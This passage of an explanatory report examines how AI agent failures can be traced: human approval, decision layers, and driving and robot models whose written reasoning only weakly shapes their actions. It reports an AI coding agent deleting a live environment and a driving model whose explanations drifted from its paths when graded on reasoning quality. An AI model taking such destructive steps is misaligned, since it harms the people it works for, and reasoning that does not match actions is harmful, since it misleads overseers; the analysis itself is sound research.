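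The two explanations can both be true. Narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion whatever Kiro chose, and a more cautious choice would have been harmless even with the broad permissions. Amazon's comparison with other tools supports its claim that the permissions were dangerous, but it doesn't show that deleting the environment was sensible.

These public accounts include neither the engineers' instructions nor a log of the commands that ran, so they can't show whether an engineer approved the deletion itself, approved a vaguer request, or was never asked. Amazon added a peer review that puts another person in a position like the shop clerk's, so its value depends on what that person sees.

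### Responsibility and usable information

There is a good case for holding reviewers responsible for what they approve, because they can refuse. A clerk who sees only a name and an amount can ask for the dates, but would have little reason to look if approval carried no responsibility. Reviewers do sometimes push back. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they found an error. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

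The opposing view is that a reviewer's approval is not a real check if the reviewer lacks usable information. If a clerk's screen shows only a name and an amount, the clerk can't tell a late refund from a timely one, so approval doesn't show that the refund met the deadline. The clerk could ask for the dates every time, but that would mean hundreds of separate enquiries to make up for one line missing from the screen.

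Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, place more of the responsibility on the agent. They point out that an agent missing information usually continues without saying so, which leaves no record of what it assumed and gives a person no chance to step in. They want the agent to pause and say what is missing, and to state the consequences and ask for explicit approval before a high-impact action.

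The disagreement arises partly because "responsible" can refer to whoever must answer for the payment or to whatever must change to prevent another like it. The shop can reasonably hold the clerk to account under its own rules even if only fixing the screen would be effective. Whatever the clerk did, the shop may also need to fix the fault that led the agent to request the refund.

To find out which repair would help, the manager can adapt the rerun test to people and show the original screen to several other clerks. The test request should appear among many ordinary ones, because clerks who expect many bad requests will look harder than they do at work. If nearly all the clerks refuse it, the manager should ask the first clerk what happened. If nearly all approve it, replacing the first clerk would change little, and the manager can repeat the test with the delivery date and the 30-day limit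 added to the screen.

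## Does splitting the loop into visible decisions make failures traceable?

The manager could put the days since delivery on the clerk's screen, but the shop's agent never has to produce that number. In the old chain of modules, an engineer could read the output "days since delivery: 42". A decision layer brings such outputs back. This separate part of the system takes in stated facts and estimates and chooses the action by an explicit rule.

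### The rule and its inputs

Sun, a researcher at IBM, describes a decision as a set of candidate actions $\mathcal{A}$, a context $c$ that holds everything the choice may depend on, and a function $\delta$ that maps the context to one action. The function must return the same action whenever it gets the same context. In a common version, it picks the allowed action with the highest utility:

$$\delta(c) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}(c)} U(a, c), \qquad U(a,c) = R(a,c) - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k(a,c).$$

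Here $\mathcal{F}(c)$ is the set of actions allowed in that context, $R$ is the reward for an action, and each $C_k$ is a cost with weight $\lambda_k$. A language model can still read the record, estimate a probability or write the reply to the buyer, but it no longer picks the action.

In the refund case, the candidate actions could be to pay, to refuse or to ask the clerk. The shop forbids the agent to pay after 30 days, so at 42 days $\mathcal{F}(c)$ contains only "refuse" and "ask the clerk". Suppose a model estimates the chance $q$ that the buyer deserves an exception, perhaps because the courier held her parcel at a depot. If wrongly refusing a customer costs the shop $60 in lost business and the clerk's time costs $5, then

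$$U(\text{refuse}) = -60q, \qquad U(\text{ask the clerk}) = -5.$$

At $q = 0.05$ the agent refuses, because $-3$ is better than $-5$. At $q = 0.2$ it asks the clerk.

If the shop pays anyway, the manager can read the stored values to find the part at fault.

| What the log shows | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Days since delivery: 12 | The part that supplied the number |
| Days since delivery: 42, and "pay" among the allowed actions | The rule |
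| Days since delivery: 42, action chosen: refuse | The code that carried out the action |

The first row still requires some investigation. A wrong number may come from a model that misread the record or from a lookup tool that returned the wrong date, so the manager also needs the tool's reply. But nobody has to check whether the model ignored the number, because the rule has no other source for it.

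### Booking a meeting from an incomplete request

Sun tested the design on a simple job, booking a meeting. The system needs a date, a start time, a duration and the people attending. The user's request leaves out up to four of these details or mentions them vaguely, as in "Jack's usual slot". The system has six turns, and at each one it can either ask the user a question or try to book. A second model plays the user and answers its questions.

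In the baseline, one model call reads the conversation, chooses between asking and booking, and writes any question. In the version with a decision layer, a model marks each of the four details as present or absent, and code makes the choice. If the last booking failed, the code chooses to ask. Otherwise, it chooses to book if all four details are present and to ask about the missing ones if not. Another model call then writes any question.

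| Details missing | Success, single prompt | Success, decision layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |

These results are for Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model, with ten runs per scenario, so the 10% in the last row is one success in ten. In those ten runs, the single-prompt agent used nearly half its turns on bookings that could not succeed.

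The comparison favours the decision layer in some ways, because the baseline's prompt was only a few lines long and lacked the rule against booking again straight after a failure. Sun fairly counts the ability to enforce such a rule as an advantage of the design, since a prompt cannot guarantee that the model will follow it. But the experiment added the rule and the separation together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

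The second model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, was the better test of diagnosis. With the decision layer, it succeeded in 75% of runs when one detail was missing, yet in 100% when two were missing. The log showed that in the failed runs, the system had correctly marked three details as present and the duration as missing, and the rule had correctly led it to ask a question. But it asked "What time should the meeting start?", which the user had already specified.

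Sun changed the instructions for writing questions to allow only questions about the missing details. With everything else unchanged, average success across two scenarios rose from 75% to 100%. The whole gain came from the scenario in which the user had left out the duration altogether, where success rose from five runs in ten to all ten. If the change had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

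An engineer could have noticed the useless question in an ordinary trace, without a decision layer. But the stored values also showed whether the model had overlooked the missing duration or had noticed it and written the wrong question, which the engineer could not have told from an ordinary trace.

In the one remaining failure, the model sometimes marked the attendees as present when the request was to meet "the usual team", and the system created an entry for a person with that name. The log shows the attendees as confirmed although the user had named nobody, which suggests that the error was in the part that reads the request.

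### How much of the gain comes from the separation?

In another of Sun's experiments, the system had to find one person in an organisation of 200 from a partial description. It could ask for another attribute, look at a candidate's profile or reject a candidate and try another. Sun ran each method 20 times per scenario and this time also included a prompt that explained the decision rule in words.

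| Scenario | Single prompt | Prompt with the rule in words | Decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people match the description | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Many match, and the first candidate is wrong | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| A wrong candidate also rules out others | 35% | 35% | 100% |

In the first two rows, writing the rule into the prompt closed most or all of the gap. The large difference in the last row came from a shortened list of candidates that the prompts never received. When a candidate turned out to be wrong, code in the decision-layer version worked out who else could no longer be the target and removed them from the list. This is a good argument for keeping records in code, but a single prompt with the same list might have done much better.

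A search experiment came closer to an equal comparison, because both versions used the same model, passages and choice of actions. The model had to decide whether the passages it had found were enough to answer a question or whether to search again. One version made this decision in a single prompt. In the other, the model estimated the chance that the passages were sufficient, and code compared the estimate with a threshold. In the 50 cases where another search would have found the answer, the single prompt succeeded 14% of the time and the split version 88%. (Sun's text gives both figures as two points lower than the table.) In 64% of the single prompt's failures, the model had written that the answer was missing and then chosen to stop.

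In those failures, the agent had the right information but did not act on it. The paired factual questions revealed the same problem in other models. Taking the choice away from the model fixed this but led to unnecessary searches. When the first passages already contained the answer, the decision-layer version still made 0.62 extra searches on average, compared with 0.10 for the single prompt. Replacing the model's estimate with a measure of how closely the passages resembled the question raised the average to 1.12. The threshold rule had not changed, so the additional searches must have come from the new estimate.

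All of Sun's systems ran on small models. Sun accepts that stronger models may narrow some of these gaps, so a company using a leading model can't count on gains like those in the calendar test. The argument about diagnosis depends less on model strength, because even a strong model leaves no number to check if it goes from record to payment in one call.

### Systems made of narrow questions

Decision models, which return probabilities over listed options, make it practical to split a task much further. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built SREGym, a benchmark that runs real cloud software and breaks it on purpose, so the cause of each failure is known. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a program that diagnoses such failures without any model that writes text.

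The program first collects error messages, recent logs and memory use, and summarises them for each component of the software. Jev picks the component most likely to be the origin of the failure. The program then gathers more detail about that component and numbers the pieces of evidence. Jev decides whether the component is the origin, is affected by another fault or is unrelated, and picks the evidence that best supports that judgement. If the evidence doesn't support the suspicion, the program moves to another component. Otherwise, code assembles Jev's choices into a report.

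In one test, a web server kept running out of memory. Its settings allowed 256 mebibytes, but every new copy started with only 16 because an add-on was rewriting the limit. The collecting program summarised 27 components and noted both the mismatch and the add-on. Jev chose the web server as the affected component and an add-on of that kind as the source of the fault. It then picked the piece of evidence that described the mismatch from 26 options. An engineer can read each choice alongside the options Jev had. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the collecting program did much of the diagnostic work, since it had found the mismatch before Jev saw anything.

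The researchers ran 21 faults five times each, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded the reports. The program passed 80 of the 105 attempts, or 76.2%. All 25 failures came from five faults that it got wrong every time, so chance is a poor explanation for them. These failures are easier to investigate than an agent's occasional lapse because an engineer can reproduce them. But their consistency doesn't identify the cause, since a program that never collects the decisive fact would fail every time, and so would a model that always prefers the wrong component.

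*System 1 agents* describes a test that distinguishes these two explanations. Its agents call software tools for medical and biological research without writing text. A decision model first chooses among all the tools and "none of these", then decides whether the chosen tool can do the job. A program called a compiler reads the tool's description and turns each value the tool needs into a multiple-choice question, taking most of the options from the user's request. For the shop's refund tool, the question might ask for the amount and offer every number in the buyer's message, plus "not specified".

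To test the compiler, the researchers replace the decision model with an oracle, a stand-in that always picks the right answer when it is among the options. If the oracle can't complete a request, the compiler failed to offer a value that the tool needed. If the oracle succeeds and the decision model doesn't, the model failed to pick the right option from those it was offered. The researchers used this test to improve the compiler but did not address the model's mistakes. The same test on the SREGym program's five failures would show whether the right cause was ever among Jev's options.

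On 1,952 requests involving 157 tools, the best of these agents chose the right tool, or rightly declined, 97.0% of the time. It got the whole request right, including every value the user had stated, 93.9% of the time. The agents asked roughly 12 questions per request, so if mistakes were independent, scoring 93.9% would require answering each question correctly about 99.5% of the time. Splitting a task into more questions makes each one easier to check but creates more chances for error.

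The agents never put a made-up value into a call, because they could only choose from the options. Language models running on the same computer put at least one invented value into 5.5–19.7% of their calls. The agents did sometimes misuse real values. In 174 requests that lacked a detail the tool required, each agent filled the gap with something else from the request 2 to 6 times, and otherwise usually left it blank for the user to supply. The language models scored very badly on these requests, but the scoring counted a model as wrong if it asked the user for the detail instead of making a tool call with the detail left blank.

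Storing the questions and answers also makes some reruns easier. On the same hardware and software, these agents give the same answers to the same questions, so an engineer can change a rule in the code and replay the run from the stored answers. The model has to run again only if a question changes. A company that rents its decision model has less control over whether the answers stay the same. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 of Jev's decisions five days later, 96.3% matched the originals.

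### Faults in the questions

A decision model gives no reasons for its narrow answers, so each one is as opaque as before. People who favour splitting tasks reply that small answers don't need explaining if someone can check them. The manager can compare "12 days" with the courier's receipt without knowing why the model chose it, whereas "pay $180" combines the date with the shop's rules and any exceptions. In *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, an account of trying Jev, the software developer Daly adds that developers can measure each check separately and replace one without redesigning the agent.

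A wrong answer may also result from a faulty question. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026), a separate project from the paired-question work by Li and colleagues, compared Jev with Laya, a small open decision model, on eleven kinds of decision that arise around an agent. In an early version of one test, Jev had to decide whether a request called for a tool and was right only 31% of the time. Anyone who saw only the answers would have blamed the model, but the program that built the questions had left out the user's request. When the request was restored, Jev scored 78.7%.

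Laya's trouble with long lists of options had a similar cause. It chose the right tool every time when there were two, but only 53.8% of the time when there were fifty. Laya's software fits all the options into a fixed amount of space, so with fifty tools the model received only about four tokens of each description.

Even when a question is sound, a model's answer can depend on how it is worded. Across four wordings and two samples of cases, accuracy on a given decision varied by 5 to 15 percentage points for both models. Reversing the order of the options changed 30% of Laya's decisions but only 2% of Jev's. If the shop's agent wrongly answers that an order is recent enough, the manager may have to try several versions of the question before blaming the model.

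The thresholds that turn probabilities into actions are another source of error. Li used half of the cases to set thresholds so that a filter would miss no more than 5% of those it should catch. On the other half, the filter missed more than 5% in about half of the trials. With the smaller sets of cases, it missed 10–17% in the worst twentieth of trials. In Daly's tests, three identical requests to Jev returned confidence between 0.80 and 0.92. The code sent anything below 0.80 to a human, so one of the three only just avoided review. The log would show which threshold let a case through, but someone still has to decide where to set it.

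These are real weaknesses, but the stored questions helped expose them. Li found the missing request and several errors in the analysis by going back to the raw records. In a merged agent, the equivalent of a badly worded question is an unrecorded step inside the model.

### Actions that nobody listed

Suppose a buyer writes that the courier delivered her headphones to a neighbour and left her the neighbour's toaster. The shop should probably call the courier, but its agent can only pay, refuse or ask for the goods back. It will choose one of these, and the log will show an orderly decision even though all three options were bad.

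An option such as "none of these" helps if the model recognises when to use it. The agents in *System 1 agents* declined 87.0–94.5% of the requests that no tool could serve. They almost always recognised requests that had nothing to do with the tools. When a request asked for something a tool could do, but with a kind of input the tool did not accept, they declined only 57% of the time on average. Language models declined 51% of these requests with written reasoning and 44% without.

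Another reply is to let a more flexible model take over when the decision model is unsure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a router that runs the chosen tool directly if confidence is above a threshold and otherwise asks a language model to reason about the choice. Daly recommends a similar division: code for fixed rules, a decision model for limited judgments and a reasoning model for whatever those can't settle. This is sensible, but it depends on the decision model being unsure when it would otherwise choose wrongly. Removing the right option from a list can raise the probability of a wrong one, so the toaster case might never reach the reasoning model. When a case does reach it, one model again interprets the situation and chooses the action, so the hardest cases no longer have visible steps.

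A refund decision depends on a few conditions that can be written as a rule, but nobody can write the rule for some other tasks, such as choosing which line of a large program to change. Li and colleagues' results suggest that stating more facts won't make up for the missing rule. Adding the correct answers to their factual questions raised accuracy by at most 7 points in all but two of the systems they tested on realistic cases.

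Sun suggests arranging decisions in levels, where an explicit rule chooses the general kind of action and another method works out the details. A programming agent could follow a written rule about when to run the tests, ask the user or stop, while the model alone determines what code to write. If a run stopped too early, an engineer could trace the failure to the rule or its inputs, but bad code would be as hard to diagnose as before.

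### Accuracy, speed and effort

*System 1 agents* allows a fairly close comparison between split and merged designs, because five of its decision models were built from language models that it also tested as ordinary agents. The table shows how often each design got the whole request right.

| Underlying model | Split into questions | One reply, no reasoning | One reply, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
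| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.4% and 89.8% | 80.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.1% and 93.9% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.7% | 87.6% | 89.7% |

Two of the underlying models were each tested with two decision models. In both pairs, the combination using a decision model from Perplexity scored higher, and it also beat the merged agents. The other three combinations matched the merged agents or fell somewhat behind at least one version of them. Splitting the task did not consistently affect accuracy, and how the developers trained the decision model seems to have mattered more. The test covered single tool calls by models small enough for one graphics card, so it doesn't show how the designs compare on long tasks or with the strongest commercial models.

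The most accurate split agent took 10.1 seconds per request, compared with 4.5 seconds for the best merged agent, and used about as much energy. A different decision model, OpenJev, was nearly as accurate at 92.9% and took 2.6 seconds.

Su and colleagues' program took a median of 14.6 seconds per diagnosis, of which Jev accounted for about half a second. Collecting the evidence took up nearly all the time, so a faster decision model would barely speed up a diagnosis. Jev cost about 15 cents for all 105 diagnoses.

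Savings can also disappear once all costs are counted. Li tested using Jev to filter out harmless requests before a language model reviewed them, and first calculated that this cut costs by 23.9%, without counting Jev's own charges. With those charges included, the saving was 4.3%, and with a more cautious threshold, the combination cost 4.7% more than the language model alone.

The strongest evidence for merged agents comes from the benchmark on which Su and colleagues tested their program. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, report that an agent from the software company Cognition solved every case in SREGym-Lite, the smaller version of the benchmark, where it had to repair each fault as well as identify it. The two results may not cover the same faults, because Su and colleagues used an older selection. Even so, an agent that is free to choose how it investigates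 can evidently do very well on a task where the program of fixed questions failed on five of 21 faults.

Rachleff and colleagues also object to the work that such structures require. Their own company and others had built special data collectors, long instructions and custom graphs to make up for weak models, but Rachleff and colleagues write that these techniques "don't scale as models become more intelligent". Developers then have to remove parts that have begun to limit the model. The compiler in *System 1 agents* is a partial answer to this objection, since its rules are general and it builds its questions from the tools' existing descriptions. Su and colleagues' collector is more specialised, because it depends on where a particular kind of cloud system keeps its evidence.

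How much of this work is worthwhile depends on the decision. The shop only needs to subtract one date from another and compare the result with 30, which a programmer could code in an afternoon without a decision model. But the 30-day limit would then exist both in the code and in the written policy that the agent quotes to customers. If the shop shortened the limit to 14 days but changed only the policy, the agent would tell a buyer on day 20 that she was too late, while the code would still allow the payment.

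## What have driverless cars and robots shown about single-network control?

Engineers have argued over merged and split designs for driverless cars since long before language-model agents existed. A driving system runs the same loop as the shop's agent, but many times a second. Nobody can write a complete rule for when to edge around a parked van, so much of the field has moved to single networks and then tried to make its systems readable again.

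### From camera to steering wheel

*DeepPicar* (2017) traces single-network control to a three-layer network of the late 1980s. ALVINN (1989), the best-known early example, dates from the same period. A six-layer network followed in the early 2000s, and a nine-layer one from NVIDIA in 2016. Each turned raw pixels into steering commands, with no hand-written rules in between.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained NVIDIA's network on images from one front camera, using the human driver's steering angle as the only training signal. They argued that the parts of such a network adjust to improve overall driving, whereas engineers tune a separate lane detector to a standard people chose.

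A year later, in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network...*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of the image that controlled the steering. They highlighted the regions where the network's activations were strongest, then shifted only those regions sideways in a sample of 200 images. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. The highlighted regions included lane markings, parked cars and roadside bushes. The test shows which pixels affected the steering, but not what the network represented them as. For example, it can't show whether the network represented a parked car as an obstacle or just as the edge of the road.

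Later networks mostly output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. Many are now vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into motion. Developers start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded driving or robot movements. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as one of two leading approaches in robotics.

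### Braking because the brake light is on

Most driving networks learn by imitation: they are trained to predict what a human driver did at each recorded moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a danger of this method with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, the network could learn to brake when the light is on rather than when it sees a pedestrian, even though the light is an effect of braking. Causal confusion is this mistake of treating something that accompanies the driver's action as its cause.

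A simple calculation shows how well the wrong rule can score. Suppose a one-minute recording has 600 frames, and the driver brakes once, for 30 of them. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes out one frame after the driver stops. A network that copies the light is wrong in only two frames, so it agrees with the driver 99.7% of the time. Its rule is

$$\hat a_t = a_{t-1},$$

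which means doing whatever the driver did a moment ago. On the road, the network itself is the driver. The light starts off, so the network never brakes. Testing it on fresh recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light accompanies braking in those too.

de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V as evidence that this happens in realistic driving. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions.

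| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove little more than half as far. The collision counts vary too much to be convincing alone, but this network did worse on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this lowered both the network's error on recorded play and its score in the game.

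Their remedy is to find out which inputs the driver really responds to. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. The researchers train one network to act on any of these sets by hiding a random selection of inputs each time and telling the network which ones remain. They then narrow down the sets using information that the recordings do not contain. They either ask an expert what to do in situations where the sets lead to different actions, or let the network drive with various sets and keep the sets with which it drives best.

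*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this explanation. It attributes the trouble to feedback, in which a network's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings rarely cover, and proposes measuring and correcting for that shift. The paper also objects that de Haan and colleagues' remedy needs an expert, although their second method needs only a score for the driving. Whichever explanation is right, a low error on recorded data does not show that a network brakes for the right reason.

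### Readable detections and forecasts

One way to make a single network readable is to train it to output intermediate results along with the car's path. Hu, Yang and colleagues did this with UniAD in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point. UniAD combines images from several cameras into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. Four modules then track other road users, map the lanes and crossings, predict where each road user will go, and forecast which patches of ground will be occupied. A planner uses this information to draw the car's path.

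An engineer can display UniAD's tracked cars, lanes and forecasts for any moment. But its modules mostly pass one another lists of numbers called queries, and the displayed objects are decoded from those numbers. The planner can also use the grid of features directly. UniAD could therefore display a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that doesn't account for that person.

One readable output does act on the path through an explicit rule. While the car is driving, software adjusts the planner's path $\hat\tau$ to find the path $\tau$ with the lowest cost

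$$f(\tau, \hat\tau, \hat O) = \lambda_{\text{coord}}\,\lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat O^t).$$

The first term keeps the path close to the original plan. The second penalises path points near areas that the forecast $\hat O$ marks as occupied. If someone erased a parked van from the forecast, the penalty for passing near it would disappear and the path could change, just as a different day count changes what the shop's decision layer does. But the adjustment still starts from the original plan, and nobody can read the reasons behind that plan.

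Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested VAD, a similar network that also outputs detected objects and a map, by altering its inputs. When they blanked all the cameras, detection broke down completely, but the planned paths barely got worse. Adding simulated rain to the images cut the map score from 47.0 to 13.0, while the average distance between VAD's path and the human driver's rose only from 0.37 to 0.45 metres. When they changed the speed reading to 100 metres per second, VAD planned wildly impractical paths. In this test, the planned path depended strongly on the speed reading and little on what the network detected.

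The test data help to explain this result. In the nuScenes recordings used for the test, the car is driving straight ahead 73.9% of the time, so carrying on at the current speed is usually a good prediction. A small network that received the car's own motion and a navigation command, but no images, planned paths that were on average 0.35 metres from the human path, compared with 0.46 metres for the best version of UniAD in the comparison. As with the brake light, the car's speed reflects what the driver has already decided. Planning without cameras did worse on another measure, with the small network's paths hitting the edge of the road 2.93% of the time, compared with 1.59% for that version of UniAD.

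This test used a version of VAD that passes the car's speed directly to the planner, and it did not include UniAD. Other networks, or VAD on harder roads, may depend more on their cameras. The result still shows that a network can produce accurate detections and a good path without the path depending on the detections.

### Written reasoning before the path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan, for example, that the car should move right because a stopped truck blocks the left of its lane. The family includes Alpamayo 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026).

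*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the original design, in which a model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion and then writes its reasoning. A second network, the action expert, refines random noise in steps into a path of about six seconds. NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with written reasoning. It had human labellers pick the causes of each decision from the two seconds before it, so that they would not cite events the driver could not yet have seen.

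Training with this text improved the planning. In difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths from the reasoning model was on average 0.868 metres from the human path, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained only to plan paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the reasoning model left the road 11% of the time and the path-only model 17%. Writing the text took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan. These results do not show that the text written on a particular drive determines the path, because the training may only have taught the model which parts of a scene matter.

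NVIDIA then trained a small version further by reinforcement learning and measured how often its reasoning matched its own path.

| Rewards used | Reasoning grade, 0–5 | Text matches path | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reasoning grade | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Reasoning grade and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Reasoning grade, match and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

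When the researchers rewarded only good reasoning, another model graded the system's written reasoning much higher, but the text described the car's path less accurately. An engineer who judged the system by the quality of its explanations would have thought it was easier to diagnose than before. Rewarding a match between text and path fixed the inaccuracy and improved the driving. But a match does not prove that the text causes the path, because both could follow separately from the same images.

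*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes an action expert that draws on the images, the motion history and the reasoning text all at once. As in a ReAct agent, the text is only one of the inputs the next stage can use.

In its guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, its newest model, NVIDIA writes that having both the path and the reasoning makes it easier to "diagnose whether a failure originated in perception, reasoning, or action generation". NVIDIA reports the quality of the model's outputs there, but not how often such a diagnosis is right. The model scored 0.433 on a test of driving reasoning, compared with 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano and 0.502 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its best-of-six path error on recorded drives was almost the same as 1.5 Nano's (0.911 and 0.916 metres). In a simulator where each action affects what happens next, it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and its predecessor 1.37 ± 0.10.

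### Editing the reasoning and watching the path

The direct way to test whether the text drives the car is to change it and leave everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. Any change of wording can move the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

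$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}},$$

where $d_T$ is the average distance between the original path and the path after edit $T$. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
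| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Negate the decision | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path changed more when its text was removed than when the text was given the wrong meaning. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. These models' written reasoning has little influence on the path, so reading it may not help an engineer explain a swerve.

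Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to the meaning of its reasoning text. Each of the three edits that changed the decision moved its path by about half a metre, while deleting the text changed almost nothing. Presumably, the images usually contain enough information to plan the path without the reasoning, but the model partly follows the reasoning when it is wrong. The largest effect was 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but it still moved the end of the path by about two metres, which could matter a lot on a narrow road.

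According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the two Alpamayo models is that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. This suggests that such training can strengthen the link between text and path, though one pair of models is little evidence.

A small effect is sometimes correct. If the edited text calls for moving left and there is a truck on the left, a safe system should ignore the text. A car that followed its written reasoning completely would be easy to diagnose, but it would also act on every mistake in the text.

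Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasoning with their paths. When AutoVLA's reasoning contained a plan to move left or right, the path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure may undercount Alpamayo's matches because it is based only on where the path ends. A car that moves slightly right around an obstacle on a road that bends left will still finish to the left, which could explain some of the 84 apparent contradictions.

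In another test, the researchers took the object that a model had named as its reason and erased it from the images. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so the text did respond to the camera images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed about the same.

Other studies also find a weak link between driving models' stated reasoning and their planning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) concludes that the models plan from shortcuts in their text input, such as the car's stated motion, and that their reasoning is a by-product. When the researchers falsified that input for GPT-4o, it described the scene correctly but planned a path that fitted the false information. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene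 affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The correlation between how well a model answered and how well it planned was only −0.1, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The researchers also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasoning, and its path did not change. They tried this in only one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' average over hundreds of scenes is better evidence, and it suggests that the text has some effect.

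### A slow planner and a fast controller

Robot builders often separate planning from movement instead. A large model periodically decides what to do, and a faster controller carries out each instruction. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a robot's record needs more than a report from each part. A robot told to grasp a cup closes its gripper on empty air. The controller reports that it completed the movement, and the planner reports that every tool call succeeded, but the cup is still on the table.

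In PhyAgentOS, the planner and the software that runs the robot are separate processes that communicate through text files a person can read. The planner writes a job, called a session, into a file. A supervising program reads the job, checks that the robot and the chosen skill are compatible, runs the skill and records the result. A verifier then examines the evidence and returns "success", "failure" or "replan". In the example, it should detect that the gripper is empty.

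Here the readable output drives the action by design, because the robot's software takes its jobs from the file. If an engineer changed "cup" to "plate", the robot should reach for the plate. Liu and colleagues write that this makes it possible to tell whether a failure came from the planning, the execution or the adapter that connects a skill to a particular robot. But the skill may be a vision-language-action model, which turns images into motion in a single network. If it reaches ten centimetres to the left of the cup, engineers can check that the instruction was right and narrow the search to the controller, but they cannot tell from the file whether the model misjudged the cup's position or moved the arm badly.

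Experiments with related designs suggest that such instructions affect what the controller does. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) found that a controller performed better with written instructions than without them. GPT-4o also did better on every task when it gave occasional instructions to a trained controller than when it chose each movement itself. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) altered either a robot model's internal plan or its action and found that the plan gave stronger control over behaviour. However, that plan is a set of numbers, so a person cannot read it.

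Separating the planner from the controller also leaves some movements unexplained. If a child runs in front of a robot between two instructions, the controller has to react before the planner can write anything, so the file will contain no reason for what may be the most important movement of the run.

Stronger general models may make the separate controller less common. Dong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 sent low-level commands directly to robots in 2026 evaluations, although such models are still worse at handling objects than at other tasks. A robot controlled this way again has one model between the camera and the motor, so engineers have no instruction file they can check to see whether the plan or the movement was wrong.
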